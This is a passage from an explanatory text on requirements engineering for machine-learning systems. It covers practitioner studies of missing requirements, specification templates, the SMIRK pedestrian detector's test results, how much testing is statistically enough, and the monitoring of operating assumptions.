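A follow-up survey asked 31 people, about half of whom had been interviewed, how important it was to share each kind of information. They rated nearly everything as important. But logs from operation, which accounted for 20 of the gaps in the interviews, received the most "not important" ratings. Lewis and her colleagues attribute this to the small number of operations staff in the survey. A team that asks only its data scientists what to document could easily leave out these logs.

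### Who starts first

The order of work also affects which requirements get lost. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports on interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. Thirteen built a model first and a product around it later, 13 started from a product, and two worked on both in parallel.

When the model was developed first, data scientists often received only some data and a goal of predicting something accurately. They then tended to neglect product needs such as ease of use. When the product was developed first, the product team could promise something impossible. For example, one project manager wanted to claim that a system had no false positives. The two organisations that developed the model and product in parallel reported fewer problems, because their data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. This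 explanation is plausible, but two organisations are too few to establish it.

In all three arrangements, model developers rarely received requirements for anything beyond accuracy and data security. Only two participants had received a fairness requirement. Two others reported integration or operation problems that arose because nobody had specified qualities such as response time.

The focus on accuracy seems to have lasted. For *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues asked 22 practitioners in 2025 which properties they test or should test. Accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers, while the next most frequent answers, including latency and bias, made up about 6% each. Actual testing may be narrower, since the question also covered what people should test.

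Requirements can also be lost when a team hands data labelling to an outside firm. One participant in the collaboration study gave several firms the same unclear specification and got back labels that disagreed widely. Another said that data collectors don't always get an overview of the project. Both accounts come from the customers' side, because Nahar and Lewis interviewed no dedicated data experts.

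### When the system changes and the requirement doesn't

A requirement can also become outdated after everyone has agreed on it. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) study this in the car industry as part of requirements debt, the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that a team has put off fixing. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They report 13 companies, but their participant list names only 11.

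The debt builds up in steps:

1. Developers retrain the model, or engineers install a new sensor, and the system behaves differently.
2. Nobody updates the written requirement, which still describes the old system.
3. Testers check the new system against the old requirement, or postpone the tests, and the next update arrives before they catch up.
4. Other teams rely on the old document and test results, so the error spreads to the data, the model and the safety evidence.

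One of their examples is a sensor upgrade that changes the resolution, range or field of view. Suppose a carmaker replaces the camera from the earlier stop sign calculation with one that has the same resolution but a field of view of 120 degrees instead of 60. With an ordinary lens, a sign near the centre of the image now has to be at a third of the distance to appear the same size. A requirement to find signs at least 16 pixels wide therefore covers signs only up to about 27 metres away, instead of about 80. The model can still pass its test, but the car may no longer have enough distance to stop.

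The other example concerns Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. An engineering manager said there used to be only the Euro NCAP tests, but countries now have their own variants, so the company has to keep several versions of its requirements. If ten countries have different versions and the cars in all of them use the same model, the company has to check the model against all ten versions each time it retrains it.

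Teams can also create debt through reasonable decisions. One machine learning engineer said that a new model may do worse at something if a more important improvement elsewhere justifies it. For example, a team might accept lower recall for cyclists in exchange for higher recall for pedestrians. If the team doesn't record this decision, the written recall limit for cyclists no longer matches the car's performance.

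Saeeda and Abraham attribute the debt mainly to AI development outpacing the work on requirements, not just to carelessness. Their evidence that requirements change is stronger than their evidence that debt follows. Most of the quotations they print describe new technology or new expectations, and Saeeda and Abraham usually supply the link to overdue testing themselves. They say participants also described postponed validation and missing documentation, but they did not measure how much debt any company had or what it cost.

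They suggest that companies keep a register of overdue tests and compliance gaps, but the study did not try this. Traceability would make such a register easier to maintain. If the 16-pixel limit had a recorded link to the camera's field of view, the engineer who changed the camera could add the limit to the register that day.

### Which gaps recur

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 interview and survey studies covering more than 4,758 practitioners, and counted how many studies reported each problem.

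| Gap | Studies, out of 50 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing specifications make models hard to test | 19 | Lewis and colleagues (2021), on missing success criteria |
| Business goals don't lead to clear model requirements | 17 | RAND; Lewis and colleagues (2021); Nahar and Lewis |
| Customers or colleagues expect too much of the model | 17 | Nahar and Lewis |
| Teams plan monitoring and later changes too late | 15 | Lewis and colleagues (2021), on missing logs |
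| Training data differ from the data in operation | 7 | Nahar and Lewis |
| Labelling firms interpret one specification differently | No separate count | One participant in Nahar and Lewis |
| Requirements debt builds up as the system changes | No separate count | Saeeda and Abraham |

Unclear goals are the best-supported gap, since different research groups found them with different samples. The last two rows have much less evidence behind them, although earlier sections described other evidence that people interpret labelling instructions differently. The sources in the table aren't fully independent, because the 50 studies probably include the one by Nahar and Lewis, and some people may have taken part in more than one study.

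A count of 17 out of 50 studies doesn't mean that a third of projects have the problem. Some of the studies concerned narrow topics such as fairness, and where a study didn't mention a gap, the researchers may never have asked about one.

Interviews also reveal only what practitioners notice and are willing to discuss. The developers of the hospital software that predicted cost in place of health need, for example, might never have mentioned the problem in an interview. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by examining patients' records. Interviews don't measure how often a gap causes harm either. A missing software version that might delay an engineer by an afternoon counts as one gap, as does a missing success criterion that might lead to an injury.

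Watching a project can reveal gaps that its members overlook. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes researchers who spent four years with software developers at a fashion company. One of them, Arvind Karunakaran, traces the projects' shortcomings to early interactions between developers and other employees. His account agrees with the interviews, but it comes from a single company.

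### Forms that prompt the missing questions

RAND recommends making sure that technical staff understand a project's purpose and setting. Several research groups have turned this kind of advice into lists of questions for teams to answer together.

Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) developed PerSpecML in Brazil and describe it in *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*. PerSpecML groups 59 concerns into system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data, and a diagram shows how the concerns relate and who should discuss them. The researchers tried it in two university courses, with practitioners, and in two case studies at a large e-commerce company. Participants found it more useful and easier to use as the researchers revised it.

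Such a list can remind a team to discuss response time, but the team still has to work out the limit. Trabelsi and colleagues included an earlier version of the catalogue in their review of 18 translation methods, and class it among those that organise requirements but provide no way to derive them.

Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe RefineML, a method that incorporates PerSpecML. RefineML separates the model work from the ordinary software work and starts by checking whether the data and the model are feasible. Early on, the team builds a stand-in that returns the kind of output the model will give, so the software developers don't have to wait for the model.

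RefineML was used for six months in 2025 on a project to detect online scams. Ten team members, the project lead and the customer's business owner then gave their opinions of it, and most found it useful. One data scientist said the user experience questions had shown that response time mattered as much as accuracy, which is the kind of requirement that Nahar and Lewis found missing. However, two junior developers found the method hard to learn or apply, and some participants warned that the initial specification could become a "dead document" that nobody consults later. An unused specification would add to requirements debt.

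The project's scam message classifier also outperformed the customer's earlier solution. But no comparable team did the same work without RefineML, so better data or skilled developers could explain the improvement. RefineML's creators also ran the trial, and one of them worked closely with the team throughout.

SEI's form is the negotiation card, part of a free process and toolset called MLTE. (DARS, the labelling method described earlier, has a card of the same name.) In the original proposal, *MLTEing Models* (2023), developers and the model's users first agree on how well the model must perform. They discuss robustness, fairness and running costs only after the model has reached that level, so they could discover late that it is too slow. The current card also covers such qualities, and MLTE now describes the negotiation as continuous.

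The card's running example is a model that searches voice recordings for a person of interest.

| Field on the card | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Identify recordings that belong to the person |
| Metric | Accuracy above 90% |
| Baseline | People are right about 60% of the time |
| Risk of a false positive | Extra work for the analysts |
| Risk of a false negative | Analysts may miss information crucial to an investigation |
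| System requirement | In normal operation, the model answers within 5 seconds |

Even in this example, if fewer than one recording in ten belongs to the person, a model that never flags anything meets the metric, like the earlier pedestrian detector that never reported anybody. The card can't prevent this, but a reviewer who saw the metric and the two risks on one page would have a good chance of noticing it. Each system requirement also has an identifier that links it to its tests. The published card has no field for changes that should reopen the negotiation, such as a new camera or a different labelling firm. Adding such a field would help limit requirements debt.

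The evidence for these forms is mostly opinion. In 2025, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners, who agreed that the list of qualities behind the card was relevant and valuable. *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) evaluated a similar template in interviews with five practitioners. People who like a form may well use it, but their approval doesn't show that it helps them miss fewer requirements.

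A small experiment could measure this directly. Researchers could give 20 teams the same project, with ten important requirements that the customer reveals only when asked, and have half of the teams use the card. They would then count how many of the ten requirements each team found. Both groups would need the same amount of time with the customer, because longer conversations alone might uncover more requirements.

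## Checking the requirements against the purpose and revising them

A team could find every requirement its customer has in mind and still set the wrong limits for the model. To notice this, the team has to check both whether the model meets its requirements (verification) and whether a model that meets them would serve the intended purpose (validation). For example, a pedestrian detector with 94% recall meets a required minimum of 93%, but this doesn't show that a car using the detector would stop for people in time.

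Paterson and colleagues recommend a safety argument that separates the claim that the model satisfies its requirements from the claim that those requirements are a valid development of the system's safety requirements. Test scores support only the first claim. For the second, the team also has to explain why its way of checking the requirements was good enough.

### Checking requirements before training a model

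The easiest check is to have experts read the requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes how SMIRK's developers did this using a formal procedure called a Fagan inspection. Each reviewer read the document alone, from a perspective that suited their expertise, and two weeks later they met to compare their findings. As a result, the developers added two requirements, that the component must recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

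They also used the reviewers' separate findings to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. The method, capture-recapture, resembles the way biologists estimate fish populations. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The reviewers have found 25 different problems, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they have the same training.

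Reviewers are probably better at noticing a missing requirement than a wrong number. It may help to ask them to describe a hypothetical model that meets every requirement but still fails at its purpose, such as a detector that always misses the same five out of 100 signs.

The simulation described earlier, in which a stand-in with built-in errors replaces the detector, can show how much the pattern of errors matters. Suppose a detector may miss pedestrians in 7% of images, the camera takes 10 images a second, and the car brakes after three detections in a row. The car must trigger its brakes within one second, and the table shows how often it would do so too late.

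| Errors the team injects | Approaches in which the car brakes too late |
|---|---|
| Misses in 7% of images, scattered at random | 0.17% |
| Misses in 14% of images, scattered at random | 1.5% |
| Misses in every image of 7% of pedestrians, and no others | 7% |

The first and last rows both meet the 7% limit, but the car fails about 40 times as often in the last. This would show the team that it also needs a limit per pedestrian. The team can also raise the error rate until the car no longer meets its system requirement, to see how much margin the limit leaves. After training, the team should repeat the simulation with the real model's error patterns, which may differ from any it thought to inject.

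The team can also write a satisfaction argument that links the lower requirements to the higher one. For SMIRK, a simple version might have these steps:

1. The radar reports a person at least 4 seconds before a collision. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car is then 78 metres from someone standing in the road.
2. The detector finds the person within a second, during which the car travels 19 metres.
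3. The check for unusual images doesn't reject the person.
4. The brakes slow the car by 20 km/h per second, so it stops in another 34 metres, with 25 metres to spare.

Writing the steps down makes it easier to see which of them could be false. Step 1 is false if someone walks out from behind a hedge 20 metres ahead, however good the detector is. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a method that adds separate arguments for confidence in the stated context, the evidence and the reasoning. Here, a reviewer could ask whether 70 km/h is the top speed, whether anyone has measured the braking, and whether the four steps are enough to guarantee a stop.

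### What SMIRK's tests showed

Engineers who had not helped develop SMIRK's model ran the final test on images that the developers had kept out of training. The table gives the results for the pedestrian detector alone and with the second model, which rejects images unlike the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
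| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also placed every pedestrian within 13 cm of their true position, well inside the 50 cm limit, and it was fast enough.

On its own, the detector produced too many false positives, partly because it classified pyramids as people. The second model rejected all the pyramids and other shapes, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concludes that the combination meets every requirement. However, the written requirement for runs of five images is success in 99% of runs, while the test used a threshold of 97%. The combination achieved 97.7%, so it fails the requirement as written. One of the two thresholds may be a mistake, but an assessor would need to know which one.

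The testers also checked the 93% requirement, which the document calls accuracy, in a slightly odd way. They divided correct detections by all images, including 5,880 with nobody in them, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The combination found the person in about 98% of the images that contained a pedestrian.

Within 80 metres, adding the second model cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. In the published results by type of pedestrian, which cover the whole test, nearly all the extra misses involved one figure, a male road worker. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, and the two models together missed him in 2,600, or 3.8%. For a woman in business clothes, the number rose only from 74 to 87. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, which probably explains the difference.

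The inspection had added a requirement that appearance shouldn't matter, but no limit on how much recall may differ between people, so a team could read 3.8% against 0.1% as a pass or a failure. The team could add road workers to the training data and set such a limit, then test on figures it hasn't used yet.

The developers recorded other weaknesses in a log for the designers of the vehicle's neighbouring systems. Partly hidden pedestrians were harder to detect, as were children more than 80 metres away. The second model also couldn't reliably distinguish people from cylinders at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres from the car.

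They then tested the whole simulated car. Their pedestrian scenarios had 2,430 possible combinations of starting point, distance, appearance, speeds and angle, which pairwise selection reduced to 25. The car began to brake in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the person started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before the impact.

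Under the test plan, a scenario passed if the car began to brake, so both collisions counted as passes. SMIRK's system requirement is also about starting to brake, and its rationale allows for some unavoidable collisions. But a driver who bought the system to avoid hitting people would want to know about these cases. The second collision deserves a closer look because the car and runner were about a second apart, and half a second of hard braking should have reduced the car's speed by nearly 3 metres per second. The published timings start from the radar's first report of a possible collision, so they can't show whether that report came late.

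### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1% of cases. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ. The team needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 cases without a failure. It needs 473 cases if it plans to accept one failure, and 628 if it plans to accept two.

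The test cases also have to be independent. SMIRK's final test had more than 200,000 images, but those with people came from 1,848 scenarios with the same three figures, so the test provides little evidence about performance on any other figure.

Testing 299 cases for each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions in the stop sign example would take 516,672 cases. Collecting that many would be a problem, and so would passing the test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate allowed, would still fail at least once in about 450 of the combinations. To have a 95% chance of no failures in any combination, it would need a failure rate of about one in 10 million. The team would have to either allow some failures, which requires more cases per combination, or group the combinations.

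Rare accidents are harder still. The lane study's target was fewer than 10⁻⁸ departures from the safe area per hour. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a company would need

−ln 0.05 / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁸ hours

of driving without a single departure. One car would take about 34,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take more than three years.

Teams therefore break the target into parts that they can test. Suppose a car needs to brake for an emergency once in 100 hours. The model fails to respond in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies, and a separate radar check fails in 1 of every 1,000 of those. The car then fails at a rate of

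1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁸ per hour

To support each of the 1-in-1,000 figures, a team needs only about 3,000 emergencies without a failure, which it could stage on a track or in a simulator.

The reduction in testing depends on the assumption that the radar check works as well when the model fails as it does at other times. If the radar check failed in 1 of every 100 emergencies in which the model failed, the car would fail ten times as often as the target allows. To test the assumption directly, the team would need about 3,000 emergencies in which the model failed, which means 3 million emergencies in total at one model failure per 1,000. Error injection can easily produce more of these cases, provided that the simulated failures have the same causes as real ones.

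Burton recommends combining measured failure rates with targeted tests of the model's weaknesses, evidence about runtime checks, and changes to the design or data, because he doesn't expect the rates to be enough by themselves. The result is still an inference, and he writes of keeping the "leap of faith" as small as possible. He also points out that software can often filter out false alarms, while misses may have no effective remedy during operation. A team may therefore have to set a stricter limit on the model's misses.

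### Searching for failures and repairing them

Since no team can test everything, it makes sense to look where failures are likely. Bennaceur and colleagues build a method around this, called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail). It has these steps:

1. The team writes down its goals and the facts they depend on, such as that the pedestrian is visible.
2. It describes the possible scenarios in a grammar, a set of rules for combining people, surroundings and behaviour.
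3. A search program runs scenarios in a simulator and favours those that break a requirement, for example through a collision, late braking or needless braking.
4. The team separates valid failures, which happen under the intended conditions, from spurious ones, which happen outside them.
5. It groups the valid failures by what stood in the way of the goal, such as a pedestrian's small size.
6. It repairs the data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirement, and then searches again.

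They tried this on the simulated car described at the start, with a detector trained on ordinary photographs. They varied size, distance, clothing and weather in separate experiments. The detector consistently missed children. At a fog setting of 50%, it also detected some adults late. They counted the failures in that fog as valid because a car could plausibly encounter it. They then tried repairs at each level.

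| What they changed | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A larger version of the detector | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Data | Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
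| Data | Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Rest of the system | Partial braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Requirement | Explicit limits on visibility, response time and confidence | No separate collision rate |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger model's late braking on its slower processing, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in the extra time, so the late braking probably had another cause.

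These percentages come from few runs. For 2 collisions in 25 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 26%. The number of runs for the 0% result isn't published. If it was also 25, the interval would go up to 14%, and if it was 5, as for each type of pedestrian in the original fog experiment, it would go up to 52%. Both repairs were clearly better than hitting every child, but we can't tell from these numbers which was better.

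The repairs also have different drawbacks. A car that starts braking at 30% confidence will probably brake for more shadows and signs, and the results don't include how often this rule causes needless braking. Further training has a less obvious drawback. The extra examples came from the same simulator as the test, so the detector may have learned what that simulator's children look like, and real children are more varied.

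Bennaceur and colleagues name several other limits. They grouped the failures by hand, no real stakeholders took part, and they didn't compare REAL with another method. The search can find only what the grammar can describe, so including a pedestrian who falls over would require new rules. They don't guarantee that the cycle will end, because a repair can cause new failures. In their example, adjusting the model to miss fewer children made the car brake unnecessarily more often than before.

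### When to narrow the conditions of use

The easiest response to a failure is often to declare that it happened outside the intended conditions. This can be the right response. Burton includes restricting the operating context among the design measures, and a car that doesn't allow automated driving in dense fog is safer than one that allows it and fails.

A team can also avoid the problem by adding assumptions to D, which can always make Jackson and Zave's relation, D, S ⊨ R, true. If D included the assumption that nobody ever walks on the road, the requirement to avoid pedestrians would hold for any software, even software that did nothing.

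One way to judge an exclusion is to ask whether the team could have justified it without seeing the model's errors. SMIRK produced 512 false positives on children, and all but five were more than 80 metres away, outside its limits. A limit near 80 metres makes sense regardless of those errors because the car covers 78 metres in the radar's 4-second look-ahead time, though someone running towards the car would trigger the radar from slightly farther away. Excluding children, by contrast, would have no basis except the model's weakness. Teams can guard against such exclusions by deciding in advance how thick fog must be, for example as a visibility distance, for a failure to count as out of domain.

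The team should also measure how much an exclusion reduces the system's ability to serve its purpose. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of driving hours but 10% of the pedestrian collisions that a braking system is meant to prevent. Excluding fog would leave the system available for 99% of driving hours but remove a tenth of its potential benefit. Advertising that still promised protection "in all weathers" would be dishonest, even if the engineers had good reasons for excluding fog.

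An exclusion also needs a way to detect the excluded condition and respond to it. If neither the system nor a person can recognise fog, excluding it will not prevent the failure.

### Checking assumptions during operation

An assumption that was true at release may later become false. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives three reasons: the environment changes, people give the system a different task, or experience in the field reveals conditions nobody had considered. Changes to the system itself can have the same effect. Paterson and colleagues want teams to keep a log of deployment assumptions that covers the sensors, the computer and the software libraries as well as the inputs. In their stop sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter library that stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the team has to repeat its tests on that computer.

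They distinguish online monitoring, which checks performance while the system runs and can switch to a backup, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements themselves are still suitable. Offline monitoring is meant to find problems like the new hazard in the prostate cancer software, described earlier.

One record can serve both purposes. The table imagines a version of SMIRK for real roads, with invented checks and responses.

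| Assumption | Check while driving | Immediate response | Evidence for changing the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar reports people at least 4 seconds before a collision | Record the time left at the first report | Brake at once | Reports often come later than this |
| It is clear and light, with a clean lens | Measure brightness and sharpness | Tell the driver that the system is off | The system is off for much of an ordinary journey |
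| At most one pedestrian is present | Count the people detected | Brake for the nearest | Groups are common on country roads |
| Pedestrians are upright | No direct check, since the detector may miss anyone who isn't | None | Drivers brake hard when the system did not |

The last row shows the limit of such monitors. A missed pedestrian leaves no detection to record, so the company has to look for indirect signs, such as a driver's sudden braking or an object that only the radar detected. Other assumptions are simple to check once they are written down. During the San Francisco power failure, for example, Waymo could have counted the taxis waiting for a confirmation.

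Monitors also make mistakes, as SMIRK's second model did when it rejected the road worker. A monitor therefore needs its own limits on misses and false alarms, and the team should include it when testing the whole system.

Field evidence can disprove a very low failure rate much more easily than it can confirm one. A thousand cars that each drive an hour a day produce 365,000 hours a year. A year without a failure would support only a rate below about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 800 times the 10⁻⁸ target. But if the cars really met that target, the chance of a failure during the year would be only about 0.4%. A single failure should therefore reopen the argument, and the company should decide this before release, when it has less reason to explain a failure away.

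Reopening the argument means repeating its steps with the new facts. Suppose the records from the imagined SMIRK show that the radar often gives only 2 seconds' notice. At 70 km/h, the car is then 39 metres from the pedestrian and needs 34 metres to stop. That leaves the detector about a quarter of a second, or two images at 10 a second, so a requirement that allows one miss in every five images is no longer strict enough. The company could require a better detector, buy a faster camera or a radar that detects people earlier, or lower the top speed. At 50 km/h, the same 2 seconds would leave the detector about three quarters of a second.
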